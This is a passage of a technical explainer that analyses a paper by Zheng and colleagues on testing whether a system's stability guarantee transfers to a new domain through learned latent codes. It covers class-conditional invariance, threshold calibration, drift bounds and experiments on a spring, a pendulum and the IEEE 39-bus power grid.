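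Testing codes instead of contexts still helps when the encoder has discarded an irrelevant coordinate, because the test will not raise an alarm when only that coordinate changes. But the better the code reflects stability, the more likely the test is to detect any change in the violation rate, even a harmless one. Under latent sufficiency, new codes fall in the violation zone with probability p1 and baseline codes with probability p0. If p1 and p0 differ, the two code distributions also differ, and an MMD test with a suitable kernel will detect the difference with enough data.

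Suppose p0 is 5%, p1 is 8% and the tolerance is 10%, so the new domain is safe. A test at the 10% level that compares the shares of codes in the violation zone, with 1,000 codes from each domain, still raises an alarm about 86% of the time. If p1 falls to 0.4%, it raises one almost every time. A perfect encoder would not change these rates, because the false alarms come from the null hypothesis.

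The first version also used the symbol α for both the tolerance and the test level. A two-sample test does not use the tolerance, so α acted only as the level, and lowering it to make the safety requirement stricter made the test less likely to raise an alarm. Suppose an operator with the encoder u = Φ(x) decides that only 1% of runs may fail, instead of 10%, and lowers α accordingly. In the running example, after a shift of +0.36, the test of the mean load with 100 contexts per domain raises an alarm 82% of the time at the 10% level but only about half the time at the 1% level. The violation rate is 10% in both cases, which is at the old limit and ten times the new one. The revised version uses separate symbols for the tolerance and the level and sets its threshold for the whole safe regime.

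## The 2026 revision: the assumption that links the two environments

The encoder in the first version's proof depended on labels from the new domain, which the operator does not have. In the revised paper, Zheng and colleagues analyze a single encoder, trained on the baseline and then left unchanged. This requires an explicit assumption about how the codes behave in the new domain. They also prove that without some assumption of this kind, the data cannot determine whether the guarantee holds in the new domain.

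### Two systems that fit the same data

Their Proposition 1 concerns contexts that the baseline never produces. If more than a fraction α of the new contexts are of this kind, there are two systems consistent with everything the operator can observe, and only one of them is stable.

Suppose the baseline contexts are loads spread uniformly over [0,1], and no baseline run is a violation. The new loads are uniform on [0,1.25], so 0.25/1.25 = 20% of them exceed 1. The tolerance is 10%. Consider two systems:

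- In system A, no load leads to a violation, so the new violation rate is 0%.
- In system B, every load above 1 leads to a violation, so the new violation rate is 20%.

Systems A and B behave identically for loads in [0,1], so they produce the same baseline trajectories. The new contexts are drawn from P1 in both cases, so no observation distinguishes A from B, even though only A is stable in the new domain. The general proof replaces the loads above 1 with any set of contexts that has probability zero under P0 and probability greater than α under P1.

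Since the data have the same distribution under both systems, any test raises an alarm with the same probability under both. If its false alarm probability for system A is at most β, it detects the instability of system B with probability at most β. Ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random with probability β would do as well. More baseline runs do not help, because they all fall in [0,1].

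Assuming that the system responds smoothly to the load does not rule out B either. Let the excursion η be 0.5 for every load up to 1, with a limit of τ = 1. In a smoother version of B, η rises by 10 per unit of load above 1. It passes the limit at a load of 1.05, so 16% of new runs are violations. To exclude every such system, an engineer needs a bound, taken from the physics, on how fast η can rise with load. If η can rise by at most 4 per unit of load, it stays within the limit up to a load of 1.125, and at most 10% of the new loads exceed that.

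A smaller share of unfamiliar contexts can also leave the answer open. If 8% of new contexts lie outside the baseline and the familiar ones contribute 5 percentage points to the violation rate, the total rate is between 5% and 13%. The proposition is about distributions, but the operator has only samples. In the running example, the baseline puts some probability on every load, but the highest of 1,000 baseline loads is typically about 3.2. After a shift of +3, about 40% of new loads are higher than any load in the record.

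The physics is the same in both domains, so covariate shift holds, but the domains' supports do not overlap. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) notes that covariate shift and overlapping support together suffice to estimate the new error rate.

### Class-conditional invariance

The assumption in the revised paper concerns the codes rather than the contexts. Let R0 be the baseline distribution of the code U among stable runs, and R1 its distribution among violating runs. **Class-conditional invariance** means that the new domain has the same two distributions:

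- given a stable run, U follows R0 in both domains;
- given a violating run, U follows R1 in both domains.

Only the proportion of violating runs may change between the two environments. This assumption is the generalised label shift of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, with the trained encoder providing the representation.

A modified example shows how the assumption gets around Proposition 1. In this version, loads between 0.95 and 1 lead to violations, so the baseline violation rate is 5%. The encoder returns "low" for loads up to 0.95 and "high" for loads between 0.95 and 1, so every stable baseline run has the code "low" and every violating one has the code "high". Training does not determine what the encoder returns for loads above 1. If it returns "high", 24% of the new codes are "high", and class-conditional invariance implies a new violation rate of 24%. If it returns "low", the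 implied rate is 4%.

Either answer could be right, depending on what the system does above 1. Class-conditional invariance holds if the encoder's extrapolation happens to agree with the physics. Baseline runs give no evidence about whether it does, however well the encoder performs on them, so assuming invariance means choosing one of the systems that fit the data.

Finding that the new codes are distributed like the old ones does not establish the assumption either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which a representation has similar distributions in both domains, but a classifier based on it does well in the original domain and fails in the new one because the distributions within each class have changed.

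An operator can check whether the new codes look like *some* mixture of R0 and R1, but passing this check does not prove invariance. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a condition under which it does. The space of codes must split into one region per class, and every run in both domains must fall in the region of its own class. Then a new domain that matches the correctly weighted mixture satisfies the assumption. But the operator would need the new trajectories to confirm that violating runs stay in their region.

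### From a violation rate to a distance

Once the assumption is granted, the mathematics is short. A fraction 1 − p1 of new runs are stable and have codes from R0. The other p1 are violations and have codes from R1. The new codes therefore follow the mixture

Q = (1 − p1) R0 + p1 R1.

The operator observes draws from Q and can estimate R0 and R1 from labelled baseline runs, so p1 is the only unknown.

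Zheng and colleagues compare Q with a fixed reference that has a violation rate of α/2:

Q* = (1 − α/2) R0 + (α/2) R1.

Subtracting one from the other gives

Q − Q* = (p1 − α/2)(R1 − R0).

To turn this into a distance, they use an **integral probability metric**, which is the largest difference in mean that any function from a chosen class shows between two distributions. The MMD and the total variation distance are both of this type. For any function h of the code, the difference between its means under Q and Q* is (p1 − α/2) times the difference between its means under R1 and R0. The function that shows the largest difference is therefore the same for every p1, and

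D(Q, Q*) = |p1 − α/2| · D(R0, R1).

The violation rate is at most α exactly when this distance is at most (α/2) · D(R0, R1), which can be called the null radius. The only other requirement is that stable and violating runs have different code distributions, so that D(R0, R1) is above zero.

With α = 0.1 and D(R0, R1) = 0.6, the null radius is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. A new domain with p1 = 0.08 is at distance 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018, inside the radius. One with p1 = 0.15 is at distance 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, outside it.

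This result fixes several problems in the first version. The codes need not be uniform, and R0 and R1 may overlap, so the code need not determine every run's outcome. If R0 and R1 do not overlap, their total variation distance is 1 and the null radius is α/2, the same limit as in the original theorem. The squared MMD can also serve as the test statistic, because squaring preserves the order of the distances.

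As in the first version, α/2 is the right centre because the safe rates run from 0 to α and a distance does not show whether a rate is above or below the centre. The baseline would be a poor reference when its violation rate is above α/2. Suppose p0 = 8% and the other numbers are as before. A new domain without violations would be 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048 from the baseline, while an unstable one with p1 = 15% would be closer, at 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.042. A threshold that accepts the domain without violations would also accept every violation rate up to 16%.

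An operator could avoid the issue by choosing one function h in advance, as in the one-sided test on a classifier's flags. A distance does not require choosing h, but it also grows when violations become rarer than α/2.

### Setting one threshold for the whole safe regime

A finite sample of codes is some distance from its own distribution by chance, so the null radius is too low as a threshold. The revised algorithm finds a suitable threshold by simulating safe domains from labelled baseline data:

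1. Train the encoder on one part of the baseline runs, then freeze it.
2. Encode the contexts of a separate labelled part, the calibration split, and sort the codes into a stable pool and a violating pool.
3. Build the reference Q* from the two pools, with weight 1 − α/2 on the stable pool and α/2 on the violating one. Keep this reference fixed.
4. Choose a grid of candidate violation rates between 0 and α, for example 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%.
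5. For each candidate rate q, simulate many batches of m codes, where m is the number of new contexts. Draw each code from the violating pool with probability q and otherwise from the stable pool. Compute the distance of each batch from the reference.
6. For each candidate rate, find the distance that only a fraction β of the batches exceed.
7. Take the largest of these distances as the threshold.
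8. Encode the m new contexts and raise an alarm if their distance from the reference exceeds the threshold.

The simulated batches have the same size as the new sample, so their distances include the right amount of chance variation. The operator doesn't know the new domain's violation rate, so taking the largest quantile protects against false alarms at any rate within the safe regime. The tolerance α sets the range of candidate rates, and β sets the quantile.

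For example, the code could be the output of the classifier from the discussion of label shift, either "flagged" or "not flagged". That classifier flags 80% of violating runs and 10% of stable ones. With α = β = 10%, the flagged share of the reference is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5%. The distance is the absolute difference between a batch's flagged share and 13.5%. For batches of 100 codes, the 90% quantile of this distance is 7.5 percentage points at a candidate rate of 0% and 8.5 points at a candidate rate of 10%, the largest for any candidate rate. The operator therefore raises an alarm when a batch has 23 or more flags, or 4 or fewer.

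The upper limit is the same as in the one-sided test derived earlier for this classifier. The lower limit exists because the method uses a distance. As long as class-conditional invariance holds, the lower limit can only cause false alarms. The false alarm probability is about 8% at a violation rate of 10%, below 1% at 5%, and about 2% when there are no violations.

### What Theorem 2 guarantees

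The theorem in the revised paper applies to a fixed encoder and a new domain that satisfies class-conditional invariance. Under these conditions, the procedure's false-alarm rate is at most β in every safe domain, and its probability of detecting any given unstable domain approaches 1 as the sample sizes grow.

The limit on false alarms holds exactly only for an idealised version of the test. If the operator knew R0 and R1 perfectly and could compute the largest quantile over *all* rates from 0 to α, the false alarm probability would be at most β for any number of new contexts. This is because the threshold would be at least as high as the correct quantile for the true violation rate.

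The real test uses estimates, and its false alarm probability falls to β or below only in a limit. Zheng and colleagues require that

- the calibration split is independent of the new contexts;
- both pools grow without bound, and the estimates of R0, R1 and the reference converge to the true distributions;
- the number of simulated batches grows without bound and the gaps in the grid shrink to zero;
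- the quantiles vary continuously with the candidate rate, and their estimates converge at all grid points together.

The distribution of the test statistic must also have no jump at the threshold. The number of new contexts can stay fixed. For the MMD with a bounded continuous kernel such as the Gaussian, the requirement that the estimates converge is easy to meet, but the theorem gives no sufficient number of labelled runs.

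Suppose the calibration split has 1,000 runs and a violation rate of 2%. With the two-valued code above, the operator estimates one flag rate from the 980 non-violating runs and the other from the 20 violating runs. The flagged share these estimates give at the edge of the safe regime has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. This calibration error hardly matters with 100 new contexts, where the sampling error is 3.8 points. With 2,000 new contexts, the sampling error falls to 0.8 points, so the calibration error is the larger of the two, and the threshold allows only for the sampling error. If the violation rate in the new environment is 10%, the false alarm probability, averaged over calibration splits, is then about 24% instead of 10%.

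Collecting more new contexts without more labelled runs can therefore make the test less reliable. Zheng and colleagues suggest using more calibration data, more simulated batches, a finer grid or an extra safety margin. When the calibration split is small, they also suggest building the reference from one half of it and the simulated batches from the other. This separation is optional, but the algorithm requires the new contexts to be independent of the calibration split.

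The test's power is also guaranteed only in the limit of many contexts. An unstable domain lies (p1 − α) · D(R0, R1) beyond the null radius, so the test eventually detects it, but detecting a small excess takes many contexts. With the two-valued code and exactly known flag rates, detecting a violation rate of 20% with 90% probability takes about 220 new contexts, and detecting a rate of 12% takes about 4,900. An operator who could observe the new trajectories would need about 1,600 of them to detect the 12% rate with the same probability.

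Like the label-shift estimate, the algorithm needs baseline runs that violate the guarantee, and a system with p0 = 1% needs about 10,000 runs to produce 100 of them. Engineers can reduce the burden a little by keeping all the violating runs and only a random sample of the stable ones, because the algorithm chooses the mixing weights itself and the share of violations in the split does not matter. They cannot substitute violations created under extreme conditions, since R1 must describe the violations that occur in the baseline.

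### How much drift the test can tolerate

Class-conditional invariance will rarely hold exactly. Proposition 2 shows how far the codes may **drift** before the test gives the wrong answer. Let S0 and S1 be the actual code distributions of stable and violating runs in the new domain. The drift is the average change within the classes, weighted by their new proportions:

δ = (1 − p1) · D(S0, R0) + p1 · D(S1, R1).

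By the triangle inequality, drift changes the distance between the new codes and the reference by at most δ. The test's answer, leaving sampling error aside, is therefore still right if δ is smaller than the gap between the undisturbed distance and the null radius. For an unstable domain this means

δ < (p1 − α) · D(R0, R1),

and for a safe one

δ < min(p1, α − p1) · D(R0, R1).

The table gives these bounds for the earlier example, where α = 0.1, D(R0, R1) = 0.6 and the null radius is 0.03.

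| Violation rate p1 | Distance from the reference without drift | Answer guaranteed if drift is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.030 | no guarantee |
| 2% | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.030 |
| 8% | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 0.030 | no guarantee |
| 11% | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| 15% | 0.060 | 0.030 |

At p1 = 8%, the most damaging drift gives stable runs the codes of violating runs. If this happens to more than 2.2% of stable runs, the new codes look like those of a domain with a violation rate above 10%, and the test raises a false alarm. At p1 = 15%, the most damaging drift gives violating runs the codes of stable runs, but the test misses the instability only if this happens to a third of them. A drift of δ changes the apparent violation rate by at most δ / D(R0, R1), so a drift of 0.012 changes it by at most 2 percentage points. An encoder that separates the two classes more widely can tolerate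 more drift.

The first row of the table is less intuitive. A domain without violations has no margin because it lies exactly on the null radius, like a domain at the tolerance. Drift towards the codes of violating runs would at first bring it closer to the reference, which does no harm. But if stable runs acquire codes unlike any in either pool, the distance grows and the test can raise a false alarm, even though the system is safest in this domain.

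Zheng and colleagues illustrated the bounds on a simulated mass on a spring, using 2,000 new contexts and 20,000 labelled ones for calibration. They gave a chosen fraction of stable runs the codes of violating runs, or the reverse, and repeated the test 200 times for each of five calibration splits. The test was usually right when the drift was below the predicted boundary and usually wrong above it. This confirms the calculation for drift of a known size but doesn't show how large the drift is in a real change of environment.

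If the operator knows an upper limit on the drift, Proposition 2 corrects for the drift by adding that limit to the threshold. This prevents false alarms but makes mild instabilities harder to detect. With a limit of 0.012, the population threshold in the example rises from 0.030 to 0.042. An unstable domain might itself have drifted by 0.012 towards the reference, so the test is sure to detect the instability, given enough data, only if (p1 − 0.1) × 0.6 exceeds 0.024, which means a violation rate above 14%. The limit has to come from outside the data, because measuring the drift requires the outcomes of the new runs.

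### Fixed physics implies a different invariance

Fixed physics implies covariate shift, meaning that the probability of an outcome *given a context* is the same in both environments. It does not imply class-conditional invariance, which requires the distribution of codes *given an outcome* to be the same in both. The two assumptions can lead to very different answers from the same data.

When hot evenings rose from 10% to 30% of contexts, weighting the 1,000 recorded runs by density ratios gave a new violation rate of 15.5%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) sets out this method for covariate shift in general.

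Now let the code record only whether the evening is hot, and assume class-conditional invariance instead. In the baseline, 40 of the 85 violating runs were on hot evenings, or 47.1%, compared with 60 of the 915 stable runs, or 6.6%. For 30% of all new contexts to be hot, the violation rate must satisfy

0.471 p1 + 0.066 (1 − p1) = 0.30,

which gives p1 = 58%. This would require 91% of runs on hot evenings to be violations, up from 40%. If the weather has changed and the grid has not, 15.5% is the right answer and 58% is badly wrong.

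Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, notes that label shift survives any compression of the inputs, such as a code, because equal distributions remain equal after the same function is applied to both. But Tasche proves that covariate shift survives compression in general only if the compressed inputs retain all the information about the class that the full inputs had. When the context fixes the outcome, this condition is the latent sufficiency of the first version, which requires the code to determine whether the run is a violation.

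Latent sufficiency limits what an encoder may discard but does not require it to discard anything. The difficulty for class-conditional invariance is what the encoder must discard. In the running example, a shift of +1 raises the average load of both stable and violating runs, the latter from 2.06 to 2.25. The encoder u = Φ(x) satisfies latent sufficiency perfectly, but it preserves this change, so the average code of stable runs rises from 0.48 to 0.68. To satisfy invariance, the encoder would have to remove the change within each class while still showing that more runs had crossed the limit.

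The consequences are easy to calculate for a simpler code that records only whether the load is above 1. Under class-conditional invariance, the violation rates implied by this code are the label-shift estimates calculated earlier. The table lists them alongside the decision the calibrated test would make with unlimited data. The test raises an alarm when the implied rate differs from the 5% reference rate by more than 5 percentage points.

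| Shift of the mean | True p1 | Rate implied by the codes | Alarm? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | −10% | yes | no |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | no | yes |
| +0.1 | 6% | 8% | no | yes |
| +0.36 | 10% | 17% | yes | no |
| +0.47 | 12% | 21% | yes | yes |
| +1 | 26% | 44% | yes | yes |

The false alarms begin at an upward shift of about 0.17, where the true violation rate is only 7%, and at a downward shift of about 0.20, even though a downward shift makes the system safer. Calibrating over the safe regime removes the false alarms caused by the point null, but only for domains whose codes are mixtures of R0 and R1. It does not prevent false alarms caused by movement within the classes.

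A useful encoder can satisfy the assumption for every possible new domain only if it already solves the problem. If every run in a new domain has the same stable context, they all have the same code, so invariance requires R0 to be concentrated on that code. This holds for every stable context, so all stable contexts must share one code. By the same argument, all violating contexts must share one code. The encoder therefore either gives every run the same code or perfectly separates stable from violating contexts, which are the two extremes described earlier.

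The training objective also conflicts with this ideal because it encourages codes to be uniform on [0,1]. Uniform codes must vary within the classes, so a new domain that favours some stable contexts over others can change R0. A small weight on uniformity limits this conflict but does not remove it.

Zheng and colleagues therefore interpret their test only for shifts under which R0 and R1 remain representative. For example, an encoder might ignore temperature changes that do not affect the system but still respond to changes in load. Which shifts a trained encoder can handle depends on the system and the training, and researchers can determine this only when they have the outcomes of the new runs, as they do in a simulation.

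## What the experiments show

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on three simulated systems: a mass on a spring, a pendulum and a power grid. In a simulation they know which of the new runs are violations, so they can count how often a method raises a false alarm or misses an instability. They compare the full method with four others:

- a two-sample test on the raw contexts, which ignores the trajectories;
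- a classifier that predicts violations from the context, followed by a test of whether its average predicted probability differs between the domains;
- an encoder trained only to reconstruct trajectories;
- an encoder trained only to make the codes uniform.

The two restricted encoders are ablations, meaning versions of the method with a component removed to find out what that component contributes.

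### Two mechanical systems

The mass on a spring is the simpler system. Its position s follows

m s″ + c s′ + k s = X₁ sin(X₂ t),

where the mass m, damping c and stiffness k are fixed. The context consists of the strength X₁ and the frequency X₂ of an external force. In the baseline both are independent draws from N(0,1). The mass starts at rest, and a run is a violation if the mass moves more than 1 unit from its starting point. About 8% of baseline runs are violations.

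Zheng and colleagues make a harmless change by raising the mean or variance of the frequency, which leaves the violation rate between 7.6% and 8.1%. They make a harmful change by raising the mean or variance of the force's strength until the rate exceeds the 10% tolerance. They also change the frequency in a domain that is already unstable, where the mean of X₁ is −1.

The pendulum hangs from a moving pivot and obeys a differential-algebraic system:

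m s″ = m g + (s − u) a

0 = ½ (‖s − u‖² − ℓ²)

Here s is the position of the bob in three dimensions, u is the position of the pivot, and g is gravity. The second equation keeps the rod at length ℓ, and the variable a supplies the force that this takes. The pivot shakes sideways in a short burst,

u(t) = X₁ exp(−(t − t₀)² / 2X₃²) sin(X₂ (t − t₀)),

with amplitude X₁, frequency X₂ and a duration X₃ that stays at 1. A run is a violation if the rod swings more than 35° from the vertical.

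The pendulum's rod has length 1, so its natural frequency under ordinary gravity is about 3.1 radians per second. In the baseline, the shaking frequency lies between 1 and 5, with an average of 1.8. A harmful change raises that average to 3.0, close to resonance. A harmless one concentrates the amplitudes around their old mean. In another pair of changes, amplitude and frequency become correlated, which is harmless if the correlation is negative and harmful if it is positive.

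For both systems, the encoder trains on 5,000 baseline runs, about 10% of which are violations, and another 1,000 baseline runs serve for comparison. Each run lasts 10 time units and is recorded every 0.05 units. The new sample has 1,000 contexts in the first version of the paper and 2,000 in the revision.

### Error rates on the mechanical systems

The table gives the errors that Zheng and colleagues reported in the first version, over 100 repetitions at a test level of 10%. The false alarms are for a harmless change of size 1, and the missed instabilities are for a harmful change of size 0.5, in the units of each shift.

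| System | Error | Raw contexts | Classifier | Reconstruction only | Uniformity only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | False alarms | 100% | 17% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| | Missed | 47% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | False alarms | 100% | 83% | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| | Missed | 0% | 56% | 100% | 90% | 2% |

In that version, all five methods used a two-sample test of the point null, so the differences come mainly from what each method tests. Only the full method has low rates of both false alarms and missed harmful cases on both systems. On the pendulum, the encoder trained only for uniformity is no better than chance, since it raises an alarm in 13% of harmless cases and 10% of harmful ones. The classifier does worse than chance there, raising an alarm in 83% of harmless cases and 44% of harmful ones.

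On the spring, however, the classifier does about as well as the full method. Both detect every instability, and the difference between 17 and 12 false alarms in 100 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the encoder improves on an ordinary classifier therefore comes only from the pendulum.

On the spring, the raw-context test missed 47% of instabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the stated sample sizes. With 1,000 contexts per domain, an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel of the usual median width should detect an increase of 0.5 in the mean or variance of X₁ nearly every time. Perhaps this test used smaller batches or a poorly chosen width. Its false alarms are easier to explain, since it correctly detects that the frequency has changed.

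The choice of harmless changes also favours the method. On the spring, both changes alter only the frequency, so an encoder whose output did not depend on frequency would raise no more false alarms than the test level allows. An environment with weaker forces would be a harder case, because the first version's two-sample test also raises an alarm when the violation rate falls. The revision's composite calibration is meant to prevent such false alarms, but the harmless changes on the spring hardly test it because they leave the violation rate almost constant.

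For the revision, Zheng and colleagues also varied the weights of the three parts of the training loss: plain reconstruction, the extra penalty for underestimating violations, and uniformity. They kept at least 90% of the weight on reconstruction and compared baseline codes with new ones in an uncalibrated two-sample test. With more weight on uniformity, the test rejected almost every time under a harmless change. With a little uniformity and some of the extra penalty, the codes barely moved under the harmless change but still responded to the harmful one. Reconstruction alone did worse in at least one of these two respects.

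These results fit the conflict between uniform codes and class-conditional invariance. They also mean the method works only within a range of weights. Zheng and colleagues could find this range because they knew which change was harmless, but an operator choosing weights the same way would need a harmless change with known outcomes.

### Comparison with simulating the new runs

If a simulator exists, one can instead simulate some of the new contexts and count the violations. Zheng and colleagues call this oracle simulation. For the spring, they simulate the first k of the 2,000 new contexts and apply an exact one-sided binomial test to the violation count. The test is valid for every k, and its power near the tolerance grows with k. With all 2,000 outcomes, it raises an alarm at 218 or more violations and detects a violation rate of 12% about 94% of the time.

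Near the tolerance, the full method raises alarms at somewhat smaller shifts than the binomial test does with all 2,000 outcomes. Under class-conditional invariance this should not happen, because a run's code adds no information about the violation rate once its outcome is known. The 2,000 outcomes are therefore the best possible data, and the one-sided binomial test is the most powerful valid test of them, apart from a small effect of rounding to whole violations. A test on codes that raises alarms at noticeably smaller shifts must be responding to something other than the proportion of violations.

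Zheng and colleagues also trained a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts the trajectory from the context. They labelled each predicted trajectory as stable or violating and applied the same binomial test. The surrogate raised few false alarms but often missed instabilities, because it predicted too few violations.

The operator could correct for much of this with error rates from the baseline runs, as in the label-shift test. Suppose a surrogate flags 60% of violating runs and 1% of stable ones. If the true violation rate is 15%, it flags 0.60 × 15% + 0.01 × 85% = 9.9% of contexts. A binomial test that compares this share with the 10% tolerance raises an alarm only about 6% of the time. At the edge of the safe regime, where the true violation rate is 10%, the surrogate would flag 6.9% of contexts. If the threshold is set from that figure, the test raises an alarm more than 99%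 of the time on the same predictions.

The corrected test relies on class-conditional invariance, as the full method does, but needs only a count of flags. It would be the natural test to compare with the full method. In the published comparison, only the full method has a threshold calibrated on baseline data, so the surrogate's low power may come more from its threshold than from its predictions.

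### Drift under real changes of context

Zheng and colleagues injected drift of a known size, and also measured how much drift the trained encoder produces on the spring when the contexts themselves change. They express this drift as a multiple of the null radius, (α/2) · D(R0, R1).

Under the two harmless changes, the average drift stayed below 0.8 of the radius. This is close to the sampling floor, the apparent drift between two independent baseline samples when the true drift is zero. Zheng and colleagues conclude that Proposition 2 covers these changes.

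The conclusion is plausible, but the measurement does not establish it. The violation rate is about 8%, so the proposition guarantees the right answer only if the drift is below

min(0.08, 0.10 − 0.08) · D(R0, R1) = 0.02 · D(R0, R1).

The null radius is 0.05 · D(R0, R1), so the allowed drift is only 0.4 of the radius, half of the measured bound.

However, much of the measured drift may be noise. In the usual estimate of the MMD, the square of the measured distance is roughly the sum of the squares of the true distance and the noise. If the sampling floor were 0.7 of the radius, a measured value of 0.8 would correspond to a true drift of √(0.8² − 0.7²), or about 0.4. The proposition also weights each class by its share of runs. If the 0.8 came from the violating runs, whose share is 0.08, it would contribute only 0.08 × 0.8, or about 0.06 of the radius. The true drift may therefore be well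 within the limit, but larger samples would be needed to confirm it.

If an operator instead raised the threshold to allow for a drift of 0.8 of the radius, the test would be certain to detect an instability only if the violation rate exceeded 18% and there were enough contexts.

Under the harmful change, a rise in the mean of X₁, the codes of violating runs drift by 9 to 20 times the null radius. The null radius is 5% of the distance between stable and violating codes, so the drift is 45% to 100% of that distance. At the upper end, new violating runs differ from baseline violating runs as much as baseline violating runs differ from stable runs.

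Such a drift can easily push a safe domain over the threshold. At a true violation rate of 9%, the proposition allows a drift of 0.2 of the radius. If the violating 9% of runs drift by 9 to 20 radii, they contribute 0.8 to 1.8 radii, which could raise the apparent violation rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues therefore attribute the early alarms under this change to drift rather than to a change in the violation rate. These alarms are Type I errors if they occur before the true rate passes 10%.

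The symmetry of the spring may explain the drift. Reversing the sign of the force flips the trajectory but leaves its largest excursion unchanged, so strong forces of either sign lead to violations. Suppose, to simplify, that a run is a violation when X₁ is above 1.75 or below −1.75, which gives a baseline rate of 8%. After the mean of X₁ rises by 0.35, the rate is still just under 10%, but the share of violating runs with a positive X₁ rises from 50% to 82%. If the encoder gives strong positive and strong negative forces different codes, the distribution of violating codes changes a great deal while the system remains safe.

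On the spring, this drift happened to make the test raise alarms too readily. In another system, drift could just as well move violating codes towards those of stable runs and hide an instability. The spring is also a favourable case, with 5,000 training runs and only two context variables. Invariance fails even here, under a simple change in the strength of the force, which is a strong reason to doubt that it would hold for a grid with hundreds of variables.

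### The power-grid benchmark

The third system is the IEEE 39-bus grid, a standard test case based on the New England grid, where a bus is a point at which lines, generators or loads connect. Živko Sokolović published the simulations as *Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment of IEEE 39-Bus System* (2024). (The first version's main text also cites *IEEE New England 39-bus test case* (2022), a different collection with 9,360 simulations and 350 features, but the numbers it gives match Sokolović's data.)

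The dataset contains 12,852 simulated short circuits, one for each combination of nine load levels, 34 transmission lines, seven fault positions along each line and six fault durations. Load and generation vary from 80% to 120% of normal in steps of 5%, and each fault lasts between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds before protective equipment clears it. About 42% of the runs are unstable. This share reflects how severe the chosen faults were and is not an estimate of how often a real grid fails.

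The dataset records active power, terminal voltage, excitation current, rotor speed and rotor angle for each of ten generators, every 0.01 seconds for 0.6 seconds after the fault ends. The encoder receives the first sample of these 50 quantities as the context. A recurrent network then takes the encoder's code and the first half of the recording as input and learns to predict the second half.

Zheng and colleagues changed both the model and the protocol between the two versions. In the first, the code had one dimension, 10% of the training runs were unstable, and the reference sample contained only stable runs. In the revision, the code has eight dimensions, and 5% of the runs are unstable in both the training set and the reference sample. They measure false alarms on a new sample with no unstable runs, and missed instabilities on a new sample in which 20% of the runs are unstable.

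| Method | False alarms, first version | False alarms, revision | Missed, first version | Missed, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw contexts | 26% | 1% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Classifier | 28% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction only | 8% | 11% | 7% | 0% |
| Uniformity only | 12% | 11.5% | 54% | 71% |
| Full method | 15% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |

In the revision, reconstruction alone does as well as the full method. With 200 repetitions behind each figure, the full method raised 20 false alarms and missed one instability, while reconstruction alone raised 22 and missed none. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both methods use the same kind of calibration, and it gives no evidence that making the codes uniform helps on the grid. According to the revised paper's abstract, each of the other methods fails "in at least one regime". For reconstruction alone, that failure must come from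 the mechanical systems.

A variant of the full method with a one-dimensional code and the MMD as its uniformity term missed 43.5% of the instabilities in the revision. Zheng and colleagues attribute the eight-dimensional version's better result to its "sufficiently expressive latent", but that version also replaces the MMD term with a normalizing flow, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. The result for reconstruction alone suggests that neither uniformity term is essential.

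It is less clear why reconstruction alone works. The recording that the recurrent network reads begins with the sample from which the encoder computes the code, so the network could predict the second half of the run without the code. Training may make the code useful anyway, or almost any encoder may preserve enough of the difference between stable and unstable runs, unless the uniformity term removes that difference. Comparing against an untrained encoder, as Rabanser and colleagues did with an untrained autoencoder, would help to distinguish these explanations.

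### Different null hypotheses on the grid

The classifier's false alarm rate of 100% results mostly from the null hypothesis. In the revision, Zheng and colleagues compare the classifier's average predictions for the reference and new samples using Welch's t-test, a two-sided test for a difference between two means. The reference sample contains 50 unstable runs in 1,000, and the new sample contains none in 950. Even a perfect classifier's average prediction would therefore fall from 5% to 0%, a drop of about seven standard errors, and the test would raise an alarm every time.

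The full method and both ablations avoid this penalty because they use a threshold calibrated for safe mixtures. A perfect classifier with a one-sided test against the tolerance would raise no false alarms here and detect the 20% case almost every time. The actual classifier isn't perfect, but it detected every instability, so it might have done well with the same calibration as the others. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the full method is better because of its codes or its threshold.

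The raw-context test is also a test of the point null. In the revision, it projects the 50 quantities onto single directions and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Ideally, it would also have been calibrated over the safe regime, since that calibration works for any function of the context, including one that returns the context unchanged.

Calibration also explains most of the agreement in the false alarm rates, because under class-conditional invariance it limits false alarms for poor and good encoders alike. The encoder trained only for uniformity has a false alarm rate of 11.5% but misses 71% of the instabilities. For the calibrated methods, only the missed instabilities show how informative the codes are.

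### How the grid samples were drawn

Zheng and colleagues create each new domain by combining stable and unstable runs from the same dataset in different proportions. As they point out, class-conditional invariance therefore holds by construction. The benchmark can show that the encoder separates stable from unstable runs when there are 50 quantities rather than two, but not whether it still does so when the grid's operating conditions change, which is the problem the operator faces.

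In the revision, the reference and new samples also share the same 950 stable runs. Only the unstable runs differ, with 50 in the reference sample and 238 in the new sample when 20% of it is unstable. Sharing the stable runs removes most of the chance variation that two real samples would show, because anything unusual about those runs affects both samples.

Suppose the code is a flag that appears on 80% of unstable runs and 10% of stable runs. In the 20% case, the flagged shares of the two samples differ by 10.5 percentage points on average. This difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points with shared stable runs, compared with 1.6 points if the new contexts are fresh random draws. A code this informative would reveal the instability either way, but shared runs would make a weaker code seem better at detecting instability than it is. A threshold calibrated on samples with shared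 runs would also be too low for fresh contexts and cause extra false alarms.

In the fully stable case, the new sample consists of only the 950 shared runs, so every repetition compares the same data. With a fixed threshold, the protocol as described can produce a false alarm rate of only 0% or 100%. The reported rates of 10% and 11% must involve some other source of randomness, such as random subsampling or a threshold that is recomputed each time. Until the code or a fuller description is available to explain them, those rates are weak evidence about false alarms in use.

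### A context that already contains the response

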